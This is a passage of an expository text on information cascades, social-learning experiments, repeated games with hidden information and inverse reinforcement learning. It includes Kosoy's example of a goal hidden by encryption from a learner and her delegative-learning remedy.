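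If the first two people both chose A, the third knows they had two tips for A, which puts the odds for A at 49 to 9, or a probability of 84%. Her own tip would raise this to 93% if it were for A and lower it to 70% if it were for B, so she chooses A either way. The fourth person can work this out, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was in and also chooses A, as does everyone after him. Sato and Shimizu (2026), in *Value of Information in Social Learning*, point out that with two signals and two actions, a choice either reveals the person's signal completely or adds no information.

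If the first two choose differently, their tips cancel and the third person starts afresh. Each new pair is right twice with probability 0.49, wrong twice with probability 0.09, and split with probability 0.42. The chance that the line settles on the worse restaurant is therefore

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 15.5%.

Wu, Poojary and Berry (2025) get the same answer from a more general formula in *Observational Learning with a Budget*. The cascade starts after three or four people on average. The table shows how often people at different places in the line choose wrongly, and how often they would if they could see all the earlier tips.

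| Place in line | Wrong choice, seeing choices | Wrong choice, seeing tips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 16.3% |
| 11 | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| 21 | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| 51 | 15.5% | 0.1% |

An outsider who films the restaurants for a year learns little more than one who leaves after the first twenty choices. Once a cascade has started, each later person would make the same choice whichever restaurant is better, so watching them doesn't change his odds. The line settles on A with probability 84.5% if A is better and 15.5% if B is, so the total variation distance is 0.69. By the two-point bound, his smallest possible chance of error is (1 − 0.69)/2, or 15.5%. He would learn more from a separate line of people who can't see the first. With three such lines, the majority is wrong only about 6.5% of the time. He could also ask a few dozen diners what their tips were.

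### How delicate a cascade is

The 15.5% depends on how people break ties. In the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), undecided people toss a coin. The second person's choice then no longer reveals their tip for certain, but two matching choices still start a cascade. With tips that are right 70% of the time, the share of lines that go wrong rises to 25%.

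Wu and colleagues found that slightly better tips can do the same damage. Suppose tips are right 70.1% of the time when B is the better restaurant, and still 70% when A is. A tip for A is now very slightly stronger evidence than a tip for B. If the first person chooses A, the second also chooses A even with a tip for B, so a single tip starts a cascade. The chance of a correct cascade falls from 84% to 75%. This is an unusual case that depends on an exact tie. Sato and Shimizu prove that with two signals and two actions, better information normally makes nobody in the line worse off, but this does not always hold in more complex settings.

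Cascades are also easy to break. Suppose a million people have gone to A, and a newspaper then prints one more tip, as reliable as everyone else's, for B. The odds for A fall from 49:9 to 7:3. The next person with a private tip for B finds the evidence evenly balanced and follows his tip, so choices begin to reveal tips again. One tip is enough because the million choices provided no more evidence than two tips.

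In *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026), people rank a list of options by comparing them in pairs. A separate cascade can form on each pair, after which everyone who compares those two options ranks them the same way.

### When a line can correct itself

In the restaurant example, no single tip can outweigh two others. Economists call such signals bounded. Signals are unbounded if there is no limit to how strongly one of them can favour either option. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that, with two possible states of the world and finitely many actions, people eventually choose correctly if their signals are unbounded but may settle on a mistake if they are bounded (as summarised in *Herding with Multiple States*, Chen 2026).

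For example, suppose each tip is a score with bell-curve noise. Most scores are weak evidence, but a very high one can outweigh a long run of earlier choices. When a run of people is choosing wrongly, someone eventually gets such a score and breaks away. The people behind her know that only a strong score would have made her do so, so they give her choice a lot of weight.

With more than two states, people can sometimes reach the right action even if nobody can get a signal strong enough to identify it. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (2024) proves that this is possible as long as one person's signal can be strong enough to displace any wrong action.

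Chen gives an example in which adding one option keeps a line from getting stuck. Investors decide in turn whether to buy a share that may be underpriced, fairly priced or overpriced. Buying pays if the share is underpriced, and also if it is overpriced, because the investors expect to ride a bubble. It loses money if the price is fair. Each investor sees a signal equal to the true state plus bell-curve noise. A very low signal is strong evidence that the share is underpriced, and a very high one that it is overpriced, but no signal is strong evidence that the price is fair. If the investors start out keen enough to buy, they will buy whatever signals they see, even when the price is fair.

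Suppose the investors can also sell a small amount, which is best if the share is overpriced. Buying is then a mistake in two of the three states, and a very high reading is almost conclusive evidence for one of those two. Someone will eventually get such a reading and stop buying. Chen proves that this line of investors ends up choosing correctly whatever they believed at first.

Initial beliefs matter in some other cases. Chen constructs a problem with three states and two actions in which one line learns the truth and another can herd on a mistake, even though the lines differ only in their initial beliefs. That can't happen with two states and finitely many actions if people rule out neither state in advance.

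More generally, richer actions help because they reveal more of the signal. If the diners announced how confident they were in A, the third person would say 93% with a tip for A and 70% with a tip for B, so the people behind her could work out which tip she had.

Seeing outcomes can help too. If everyone visited a restaurant and reviewed it honestly, people would soon learn whether it is any good. But *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes* (Danenberg and Wolitzky, 2026) studies people who see evidence of how earlier choices turned out without seeing the choices themselves. These people learn the truth when their private signals are very noisy, but not when the signals are very accurate. A farmer who sees his neighbours' harvests, but not which seed they sowed, can compare the seeds only if he can guess who sowed what, and this is harder when his neighbours are better informed.

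How much of the line people can see also matters. In *Informative Imitation* (2026), they see only the last few choices and can't tell how long a run has lasted. A run then becomes more informative when people with no information of their own join it more readily. This makes joining more attractive to others like them, so the same society can settle into more than one stable pattern, with more informative runs in one than in another.

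The people in all these lines act once. Luo and Wolitzky (2026), in *Folk Theorems for Social Learning*, instead consider a large group of patient people who each receive one signal and then act repeatedly in full view of one another. With two states, two signals and two actions, they find two different equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by acting differently. In the good one, a few "bellwethers" begin by acting on their signals, even when the other action looks better for the moment, because this may lead the others to reveal theirs. Almost everyone then does nearly as well as if they knew the truth. In the bad one, people hold back because acting on a signal would make others wait longer to act on theirs, and they do hardly better than they would alone. An observer who knows the payoffs and the quality of the signals therefore also has to know which equilibrium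 the group is in to tell how much the choices reveal.

### Learning that never stops but hardly moves

With unbounded signals, people in the line eventually settle on the right choice, but this can take a very long time. *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning* (Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz, 2017) measures progress by the logarithm of the odds that an outside observer gives to the truth. If the observer sees the signals, this logarithm grows in proportion to the number of people, t. If the observer sees only choices, it always grows more slowly than t, and with bell-curve signals it grows in proportion to √(log t).

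To square his odds, an observer who sees people's signals needs about twice as many people. An observer who sees only their choices needs, in the long run, the fourth power of the number, such as a hundred million people instead of a hundred. The longer a correct run of choices lasts, the stronger a contrary signal would have to be to make anyone leave it. Almost nobody gets such a signal, so the observer already expects the next person to stay and learns very little when they do.

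Wrong runs are hard to leave for the same reason. With bell-curve signals, people are certain to stop making mistakes eventually, but the expected time until they do is infinite because long delays are too common. The chance that the first mistake comes from person number t falls only slightly faster than 1/t. When very strong signals are more common, the expected time is finite.

Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, asked whether a planner could help people in the line learn faster by choosing what each person sees of the past and by paying people to go against the crowd. For a broad class of unbounded signals, they found that if the expected number of wrong choices is infinite without the planner, no policy with a finite budget makes it finite. A person who gets precise information about the past relies on it, so her choice reveals little. Giving her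 vaguer information makes her choice reveal more, but also makes her more likely to be wrong. The planner needs an unlimited budget because he has to keep offering large rewards for leaving the crowd, but he can spend almost none of it because hardly anyone collects them.

Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014), in *Rational Groupthink*, found a similar limit for a fixed group of people who act repeatedly. In every period, each person gets a new signal, acts, and sees what everyone else did. Each would eventually learn the truth alone, so the paper measures how much faster they learn together. When the signals follow a bell curve, a group of any size that sees only actions learns more slowly in the long run than four people who share their signals. A group of 1,000 therefore uses at most 0.4% of its information.

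If the group agrees on the wrong action early on, each person has a good reason to stick to it because everyone else does. After a while each person's own signals point to the right action, but nobody can see that the others' signals do too, so they can all go on making the same mistake for a long time. A larger group contains more people who might dissent, but each of them faces a larger consensus.

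Harel and colleagues assumed that people always do what looks best at the moment, but Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, showed that the limit holds without this assumption. The slowest learner's chance of error shrinks no faster than one fixed exponential rate, whatever the group size, network or rules of behaviour. People must usually stay with a consensus that their own signals contradict in order to avoid mistakes, but they must sometimes leave it to inform others. Even a planner who dictates what everyone does can't avoid this conflict. In the line that Brandl, Huang and Jain studied, by contrast, such a planner could keep the expected number of mistakes finite, so the obstacle there is that people choose for themselves.

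### Cascades in the laboratory

Real people may not reason as carefully as the people in these models, but cascades also occur in experiments. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the first experiment to document them in 1997, and other researchers later found them under different reward systems. Cascades occur among professionals as well as students. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe an experiment in which traders at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals.

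But Georg Weizsäcker pooled the data from earlier experiments in 2010 and found that people copied others less often than was good for their earnings. On average, they went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above about 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough. The third person in the restaurant line, with a tip for B after two choices of A, faces odds of 7 to 3 that the tip is wrong, just high enough for the average subject to join the cascade. A later study with more data found a weaker bias, and a 2022 study found the bias only when a person's signal conflicted with what others had done. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work.

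This stubbornness hurts the person who shows it but helps those behind her. If everyone in the restaurant line waited to copy the others until one restaurant led by three choices instead of two, only 7% of lines would settle on the wrong restaurant.

People can also copy too much. Erik Eyster, Matthew Rabin and Weizsäcker had subjects move four at a time, so that the choices in each round drew on the same earlier information. Subjects should sometimes have done the opposite of what they saw, to avoid counting that information repeatedly, but they rarely did. On average they would have earned more by ignoring everyone else.

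Agranov and colleagues tested Harel and colleagues' repeated setting with 606 subjects. A computer chose an urn with six red and four green balls or one with six green and four red, and the subjects guessed which. Each game lasted 20 rounds. In every round, each subject made a guess and then saw a ball drawn from the urn, which matched the urn's main colour 60% of the time. At the end, one randomly selected guess earned $20 if right and $5 if wrong.

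Some subjects saw only their own draws. Others, in groups of eight, also saw the group's guesses, the group's draws, or both. Perfect reasoners would be right in the last round 81% of the time if they saw only their own draws, about 90% if they also saw the group's guesses, and more than 99% if they saw all the draws.

The real subjects did worse than this, but the order was the same. Averaged over the game, those who saw the group's guesses were right 7.6 percentage points more often than those who saw only their own draws. Those who saw the group's draws instead of its guesses gained another 7.8 points. (These last two groups also differed in where they played, one in a laboratory in San Diego and the other online from Ohio State, but a treatment that ran in both places gave similar results.)

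Subjects who saw both draws and guesses did best, about 13 points better than those who saw only the guesses. They were also 5.1 points ahead of those who saw only the draws, but the evidence for this difference is weaker than for the others because its standard error is 2.8 points. Someone who has seen every draw can learn nothing more about the urn from other people's guesses, but many subjects counted badly. Even in the second round, with only eight balls to count, about 16% failed to choose the best-supported colour. Subjects relied on other people's guesses when the tally was close, which corrected some of their own mistakes, and mostly ignored those guesses when the tally was clear.

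Agranov and colleagues also ran groups of four. When subjects saw both draws and guesses, those in groups of eight were right 6.5 points more often than those in groups of four. When they saw only guesses, the difference was 0.8 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits Harel and colleagues' finding that extra people add little when only their actions are visible, although that finding concerns the long run and these games lasted 20 rounds. A simulation of perfect reasoners predicts that larger groups gain about 4 points on average in a game this short. With a standard error of 2.2 points, the experiment can't rule out a gain of that size.

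## Game players whose moves do not show what they know or want

An opponent who can predict a player's moves, or infer what he knows, can use this against him. Good players therefore often choose their moves at random, and sometimes ignore information that would help them if nobody were watching.

### A payoff that appears in the opponent's moves

Two players, Row and Column, choose heads or tails at the same moment. Column wins 1 if the choices differ. Row wins an amount a if both choose heads and 1 if both choose tails. When a = 1, this is the game of matching pennies. A learner knows all the rules except the value of a, and hopes to find it by watching many rounds.

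If Row always played heads, Column would always play tails, and Row would want to switch. So in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing only his own policy, both must randomise. A player is willing to randomise only if heads and tails earn him the same on average.

Let p be the probability that Row plays heads. Column wins with heads if Row plays tails, which has probability 1 − p, and with tails if Row plays heads, which has probability p. These are equal only if p = 1/2. Now let q be the probability that Column plays heads. Row earns aq on average from heads and 1 − q from tails, and these are equal only if

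q = 1/(1 + a).

Row plays heads half the time whatever his payoff a is, so a learner cannot infer a from his moves. Column plays heads on 50% of rounds if a is 1, 20% if a is 4, and 10% if a is 9. The learner should therefore watch Column and calculate a = (1 − q)/q, where q is the fraction of rounds on which Column plays heads. About 130 rounds are enough to tell a = 4 from a = 9 with a 5% chance of error either way.

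In the courier's case, the tunnel's crossing time never affected which route was best. Here, a larger a would lead Row to play heads more often if Column's play stayed the same. But Column plays heads less often, just enough to make Row indifferent between heads and tails again. The payoff still matters a great deal to Row, who wins an average of a/(1 + a) per round, or 0.5 when a = 1 and 0.9 when a = 9.

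This method works only if Column knows a, since otherwise his moves can't depend on it. The method also recovers only the ratio of Row's two prizes, because doubling both would not change how either player behaves.

### How people play it

In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) compared this prediction with laboratory data. Jack Ochs had run the game with a = 1, 4 and 9, randomly matching 16 subjects in each version for 56 to 64 rounds. His Row players chose heads more often when it paid them more, so their moves did reveal something about their own payoffs.

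McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber later found a similar pattern. Their Row players chose heads on 64% of rounds when a = 9, over six sessions, and on 55% when a = 4. The 55% figure comes from only two sessions, one at 46% and the other at 64%. A 2023 report found essentially no such effect among Row players in similar games in China, so a learner can't count on it.

Column players shifted their play in the predicted direction, but not as far as the equilibrium. They chose heads on about 23% of rounds when a = 9, where the equilibrium is 10%, and on about 32% when a = 4, where it is 20%. A learner who put these frequencies into the formula would estimate a at 3.4 instead of 9, and at 2.1 instead of 4.

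Goeree and colleagues explain the data with noise and risk aversion. In their model, players choose the better option more often than the worse one, but not always, and they value a prize nine times as large at less than nine times as much. In the best fit to the McKelvey data, a prize of x is worth about x^0.57 to a player, so a prize of 9 is worth 3.5 times as much as a prize of 1, and a prize of 4 is worth 2.2 times as much. These figures are close to the learner's "wrong" estimates, so Column's moves seem to reflect how much Row values his prizes rather than how much money they contain.

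The exponent was estimated partly from the same data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But Goeree and colleagues got almost the same exponent from Ochs's games and from a new game of their own. They had the subjects of the new game choose between lotteries as well, where there was no opponent to outguess, and those choices showed risk aversion too, though somewhat less. Explaining why Row's choices shift also requires noise. Column's only prizes are 0 and 1, so with risk aversion alone, Row would still have to play heads half the time to keep Column indifferent.

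### Acting on knowledge gives it away

In matching pennies, both players know the payoffs, but Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied repeated games in which only one player does. They developed the theory between 1966 and 1968 in a group at the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, according to Kreps and Petrosyan. Negotiators there had reason to care how much a side reveals by acting on what it knows.

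Suppose that valuable goods are equally likely to be in either of two warehouses, north or south. A thief knows which one and a guard does not. Every night the thief enters one warehouse and the guard watches one. The thief gains 1 if he enters the warehouse with the goods while the guard is at the other, and the guard loses the same amount. Each morning both learn where the other went, but the guard can't tell whether anything is missing. The goods never move or run out.

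This is one of the basic examples that Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, takes from Aumann and Maschler. He writes the thief's payoffs as two matrices, with rows for the thief's choices and columns for the guard's. If the goods are in the north, the matrix is diag(1, 0), with 1 and 0 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If they are in the south, it is diag(0, 1).

A thief who goes straight to the goods earns 1/2 on average on the first night, when the guard can only guess. The next morning the guard knows which warehouse holds the goods, and he watches it from then on. The thief earns nothing more, so his average per night tends to 0.

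Instead, he can ignore what he knows and choose a warehouse by coin toss every night. He enters the right warehouse half the time, and the guard is at the other one half the time, so he earns an average of 1/4 per night. That is 25 over 100 nights, compared with a total of 1/2 for the thief who used his knowledge at once. The thief's choices are equally random wherever the goods are, so the guard always considers the two warehouses equally likely to hold them. A thief who knew which night was the last could toss coins until then and use his knowledge that night, for an extra 1/4.

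### When to hide, tell or half-tell

Aumann and Maschler found a general rule for how much an informed player should reveal. Let p be the probability the guard assigns to the north warehouse, and let u(p) be the most the thief can guarantee per night if he behaves the same way in both states. Under that restriction, he does best by entering the north warehouse with probability 1 − p, which earns p(1 − p) wherever the guard goes. So u(p) = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 at even odds.

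The thief can also move the guard's belief by letting his choices depend on the state. For instance, he could behave so that the guard's belief ends up at 3/4 half of the time and at 1/4 the other half. He can produce any spread of beliefs whose average equals the guard's original belief. He can then stop revealing information and earn u at the belief the guard has reached.

On a graph of u, splitting the belief in two gives the thief a payoff on the straight line between two points of the curve. His best payoffs form the lowest curve that lies on or above u and never bends upwards. Mathematicians call this curve the concavification of u, or cav u. Aumann and Maschler proved that the informed player's long-run payoff is exactly cav u(p).

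The thief can guarantee this much by splitting the guard's belief. He can't get more, because a belief between 0 and 1 that is right on average can't keep moving by large amounts. If two states start out equally likely, Renault's bound limits the average nightly change in the probability the guard gives to either state to 1/(2√T) over T nights. This is 0.05 for 100 nights and 0.005 for 10,000. So on nearly all nights of a long game, the thief must behave almost the same way in both states, and he can earn hardly more than u at the guard's current belief.

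The thief does best by telling the guard nothing, because his u is dome-shaped and every straight line between two of its points runs below it. Moving the guard's belief to 3/4 or 1/4 would reduce the thief's earnings from 1/4 to 3/16 per night, and telling the guard everything would reduce them to 0.

If the signs of the payoffs are reversed, the same player loses 1 whenever he enters the marked warehouse while the guard is at the other. Then u(p) = −p(1 − p), whose graph is bowl-shaped. If he hides what he knows, he loses 1/4 per night at even odds. But he can go to the unmarked warehouse every night and lose nothing. The guard soon learns which warehouse is marked but cannot use this knowledge, so full revelation is best.

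Some games reward partial revelation. In another of Renault's examples, the informed player chooses between two rows and the uninformed player among three columns, with these payoffs to the informed player:

| State and row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| State a, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| State b, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| State b, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

When states a and b are equally likely, a player earns nothing whether he hides the state or reveals it. If he hides it, his opponent always plays Right, where the payoffs average 0. If he reveals it, his opponent plays Middle in state a and Left in state b.

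The informed player does better by choosing a row once, at random, and playing it forever. He picks the top row with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b. An opponent who sees the top row believes the state is a with probability 3/4. Given that belief, he expects to lose 3, 1 or 1 per round, depending on which of the three columns he plays. The informed player therefore earns at least 1 per round on average. The opponent never becomes more than 75% sure of the state, so his best guess still has a 25% chance of being wrong after a million rounds.

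An outsider may do even worse. To work out these probabilities, he has to know how the informed player chooses a row, and he can't learn that from the moves alone.

The rule for what an informed player can secure applies to more than long-run average payoffs. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extend it to any payoff that depends only on how the game goes in the long run. They also give an example in which the opponent can't limit the informed player to the amount he can secure, so the game has no value.

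### A goal hidden by encryption

The guard learns nothing from the coin-tossing thief because the data contain nothing to learn. In 2016 Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, described a different obstacle, in which an agent's behaviour completely determines its goal but nobody could work out that goal in a reasonable time. She presented it as a limit on inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to recover an agent's reward function from its behaviour.

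A teacher wants either 0 or 1, and a student has to learn only which. The student watches many episodes and then has to take the teacher's place. Each episode uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it efficiently. It also uses parity, which is 0 if a set of bits contains an even number of 1s and 1 otherwise. An episode goes as follows, with one character left out for now.

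1. A gamemaster, who is part of the environment and knows which bit the teacher wants, creates two pairs of keys and publishes the public ones.
2. The teacher makes up two random messages, encrypts one with each key, and posts the results.
3. The gamemaster decrypts both messages and secretly tosses a coin. He then announces a set of positions in each message. After heads, he picks the positions so that one message has parity 0 there and the other has parity 1. After tails, he picks them so that both have the parity the teacher doesn't want.
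4. The teacher reveals one of the original messages. He gets one point for revealing it honestly and another if its parity is the one he wants.

If only one message has the parity he wants, he reveals that one. Otherwise he picks one at random. There are four cases:

| Teacher wants | Secret coin | Parities of the two messages | Parity he reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| 0 | tails | 1 and 1 | 1 |
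| 1 | heads | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1 | tails | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The teacher reveals each parity half the time, whichever bit he wants, so the revealed parity alone does not show the student which bit that is. The student would also have to read the message the teacher leaves encrypted, to learn whether the two parities differ. If they differ, the teacher wants the parity he revealed, and if they are the same, he wants the opposite parity.

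A student with unlimited computing time could therefore find the goal from a single episode by trying every possible message until one encrypts to what the teacher posted. The goal is statistically identifiable, and the total variation distance between the two sets of data is 1. But the number of messages to try doubles with every extra bit. If secure public-key encryption exists, a student whose computing time grows only polynomially with message length does at most negligibly better than one who never watched the teacher. The teacher and the gamemaster need only modest computing power.

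The remaining character is an adversary, who gains whatever the teacher loses. The teacher loses a point if the adversary guesses a certain parity of the encrypted messages in advance. He loses another if he reveals an unwanted parity and the adversary guessed which message he would choose. These penalties force the teacher to be unpredictable wherever his choice is otherwise free. Without the adversary, a teacher who wanted to help could signal what he wants through those choices, for example by revealing the first message on every tails episode if he wants 0 and the second if he wants 1.

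If the adversary guesses at random, the teacher averages 0.75 points per episode. A student who takes over and guesses the goal averages 0.375, since he scores 0.75 if he guesses correctly and nothing otherwise.

### Is the example too hostile?

Some readers objected that it is no surprise if an environment designed to thwart the learner can stop him learning. One pointed out that the teacher could give up the reward from one episode to announce what he wants. Another thought such adversarial environments had little in common with the real difficulty of learning human preferences, which are complicated but not encrypted. He noted that engineers routinely solve large cases of problems that are intractable in the worst case, and saw no reason why learning preferences should be different.

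Kosoy agreed that a sufficiently patient teacher would accept a loss to send a signal. But she did not want to rely on such signals, because people can't state their preferences precisely, which is the reason for trying to infer them from behaviour.

She also denied that the result was obvious. Some algorithms for slot machines perform well even when an adversary sets the payoffs, so the presence of an adversary doesn't by itself make learning impossible. She argued that if adversarial environments are a special case, someone should define a natural class that excludes them but still allows other agents as clever as the learner. She expected that in a typical environment a learner could extract some but not all of the important information about a goal, and she invited her critics to prove otherwise.

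The example rules out a guarantee that covers every environment, which is what Kosoy wanted. It doesn't show how often ordinary behaviour hides a goal in this way, and neither side offered evidence on that. The critics' examples of problems that engineers solve in practice are encouraging, but they come from other fields.

Her proposed remedy is to let the student take control at moments the environment can't detect. He would switch unpredictably between imitating a teacher who wants 0, imitating one who wants 1, letting the real teacher play, and acting on his best guess so far. Taking control would help in this game because a student who plays an episode himself has written both messages, so he knows both parities. If they are the same, as they are in half of the episodes, the goal is the other bit. But if the gamemaster knew that the student was playing, he could always choose positions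 with different parities, and the student would learn nothing.

Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the idea of sharing control by letting the learner hand any decision to an advisor who knows both the environment and the reward function. Kosoy proves that the learner will obtain most of the possible reward if his initial list of hypotheses includes the truth and he plans far enough ahead. The learner can also avoid traps, meaning mistakes he could never undo, by consulting the advisor before risky actions.

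The theorem requires a very good advisor, as Kosoy acknowledges. His mistakes must become rarer as the learner plans further ahead, and her follow-up, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, notes that he must be more likely to choose the best action than any other action. The theorem also doesn't account for limits on computing time, so it doesn't solve the encryption problem that led to it.

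### Recovering payoffs from play

Most players do not use encryption, but a learner still has trouble inferring their payoffs because many different games can produce the same moves. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that any behaviour is an equilibrium if every payoff is zero. They therefore estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit the players' moves, and work out how many observations this takes.

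A wide range of rewards can explain the same play. Suppose two people each play heads half the time. They might be playing matching pennies, where one wants to match and the other doesn't. Or both might win a prize for matching, since playing heads half the time is also an equilibrium of that game, though a poor one for both. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) shows that this can happen more generally, so a learner may be unable to tell whether the players are partners or rivals. A single agent's reward function is also ambiguous, but in a game, the same payoffs can support several equilibria as well, some better for the players than others.

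Noise makes the problem easier. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the recovery of payoffs from exact equilibrium play as generally ill-posed, meaning that the data don't determine a unique answer. With noise of the right kind, each player's odds reveal how strongly he prefers one action to another. If μ is the opponent's policy and r(μ, b) is a player's average reward for action b against it, then

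log [P(b) / P(b′)] = η × [r(μ, b) − r(μ, b′)].

The number η measures how reliably the player picks the better action. At η = 0 he chooses at random, and as η grows he approaches perfect play.

In matching pennies, this lets a learner use both players' moves. Suppose Row plays heads on 60% of rounds and Column on 30%. Column earns 0.4 on average from heads and 0.6 from tails, so his 3-to-7 odds of playing heads imply that η is about 4.2. If Row has the same η, his 6-to-4 odds imply that heads earns him about 0.1 more than tails, so a is about 2.65. A learner who assumed exact equilibrium would use only Column's moves and conclude that a was 2.33.

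This estimate of a depends on the assumption that Row and Column are equally reliable. If Row's η were 1, the same frequencies would imply that a is about 3.7. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* covers the case where the learner has to estimate the payoffs and the players' reliability together.

In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive the exact condition for recovering the payoffs of noisy zero-sum games, assuming the payoffs are a weighted sum of known features. The learner then has to find only the weights. Each comparison between two actions gives one linear equation, and the learner needs at least as many independent equations as there are weights. Watching only one player, who has m actions, against a fixed opponent gives at most m − 1 independent equations.

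If each player has two actions and we assume nothing about how the payoffs are related, this leaves one equation for four unknown rewards. More rounds against the same opponent make that equation more accurate but do not add another.

### Recovering only what the leader needs

A learner who wants to play well may not need to know all the payoffs. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a game in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds noisily, in the way just described. The leader knows his own rewards and wants to learn enough about the follower's to choose a good policy. His loss is how much less he earns with the chosen policy than he could have earned if he had known the follower's rewards.

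They prove that watching a fixed pair of policies can fail even by this more lenient standard. Their proof uses two games, which can be described using the paper's wildlife protection setting. Each day, rangers patrol either the river or the hills. Poachers know how often the rangers patrol each place, and then enter either the reserve or a valley where they do no harm. The rangers earn 1 when the poachers choose the valley. In the first game, river patrols push the poachers towards the valley and hill patrols push them towards the reserve. In the second game, these effects are reversed.

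The rangers have always split their patrols evenly, so the two effects cancel and the poachers choose the valley half the time in both games. The records therefore have the same distribution in both, however many years they cover. If η is 1, the rangers could raise the share of poachers in the valley to 62% by always patrolling the river in the first game, or the hills in the second. The opposite choice in either game would lower it to 38%.

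Whatever policy they choose, their losses in the two games add up to about 0.245. Since the total variation distance is 0, the two-point bound implies that their expected loss is at least 0.12 in one of the games. If they continue to split the patrols evenly, they lose only that amount in both. If η is 5, the corresponding loss is 0.42.

The rangers can't tell these two games apart only because their policy leaves the poachers exactly undecided. If they patrolled the river on 70% of days, they could. But for any fixed policy, Bergerault and colleagues can construct another pair of games that the rangers couldn't tell apart, so the rangers need to vary their policy. In the example with η = 1, they could learn which game they were in by patrolling only the river for about 40 days, with a 5% chance of error.

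Even if the rangers tried every patrol policy, they would not learn all of the poachers' rewards. For example, the poachers might dislike hill patrols equally wherever they themselves go. This dislike would never affect their choice between the valley and the reserve, so the rangers can't learn about it from those choices and don't need it to predict how the poachers will respond to a patrol policy. With two actions on each side, the poachers have four unknown rewards, but the rangers need only two quantities, which are the poachers' preference for the valley over the reserve under each kind of patrol.

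Bergerault and colleagues give a method for choosing experiments to learn the quantities that do matter. After a warm-up phase, the leader fits the follower's rewards to all the responses so far. He then picks the policy whose response should most reduce the remaining uncertainty, and repeats both steps. With d weights to learn and K rounds after the warm-up, his loss is at most on the order of d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that in the worst case no method can make the loss shrink faster than 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

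The warm-up can be long because a follower who almost always picks his best action rarely shows how close the alternatives were, much like the skilled gambler who rarely pulls the worse machine. Its length in the theorem includes the factor e^(2ηS), where S is a limit on the size of the weights. This factor is about 7 if ηS is 1 and about 22,000 if ηS is 5. The leader can run the method with a short warm-up or none, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

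Bergerault and colleagues tested the method on a simulated anti-poaching task. In some tests, it learned from 1,600 observed poacher actions. The method matched or beat the alternatives, which included choosing patrol policies at random and learning from a fixed expert who already played an equilibrium. The simulated poachers followed the assumed response rule, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with real poachers, who might respond differently or deliberately mislead the rangers. A poacher who expected the rangers to learn from his choices would have the same reason as the thief to hide what he wants.

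## Inferring a goal from optimal behaviour

A learner who has watched an agent long enough to know its whole policy, and who knows where every action leads, still can't recover its reward function, although for some purposes he doesn't need to. This is true even if the agent acts alone and doesn't care who is watching. Such an agent should be much easier to understand than poachers, who respond to patrols and may want to mislead the rangers.

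### A cat in two rooms

The usual model of such an agent is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a probability p(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a). What happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, measures the agent's patience. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. The agent chooses the policy that maximises the expected value of

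r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

A cat lives in a house with two rooms, L and R. At every step it can stay where it is or move to the other room, and its discount factor is 0.9. R has a radiator, so staying there gives a reward of 1. The door is stiff from the L side, so moving from L gives a reward of −0.1. Staying in L and moving from R both give a reward of 0.

A cat that stays in R forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From L, moving once and then staying in R is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.9, while staying in L forever is worth 0. So the cat moves when it is in L and stays when it is in R.

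For the cat, inverse reinforcement learning means working backwards from this policy to the four rewards. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its modern form in 2000. By then, economists had spent more than a decade on nearly the same problem, which they called dynamic discrete choice, according to Rawat and Rust's survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

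Engineers want to infer the reward from behaviour because it is hard to specify by hand for a task like cleaning a table. Economists want to infer it to predict the effects of changes nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for past sales to show what a lower one would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated what Danish car owners want and simulated how they would behave under other tax rates.

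### Rewards that nobody can tell apart

Choose any function h that gives a number to each state, and replace the reward by

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the states that the action might lead to. At each step the agent now receives γh for the state it is about to enter and pays back h for the state it is leaving. One step later it pays back h for the new state. Discounting shrinks that payment by a factor of γ, so it exactly cancels what the agent received. Over an endless run everything cancels except the very first payment, −h(s₀).

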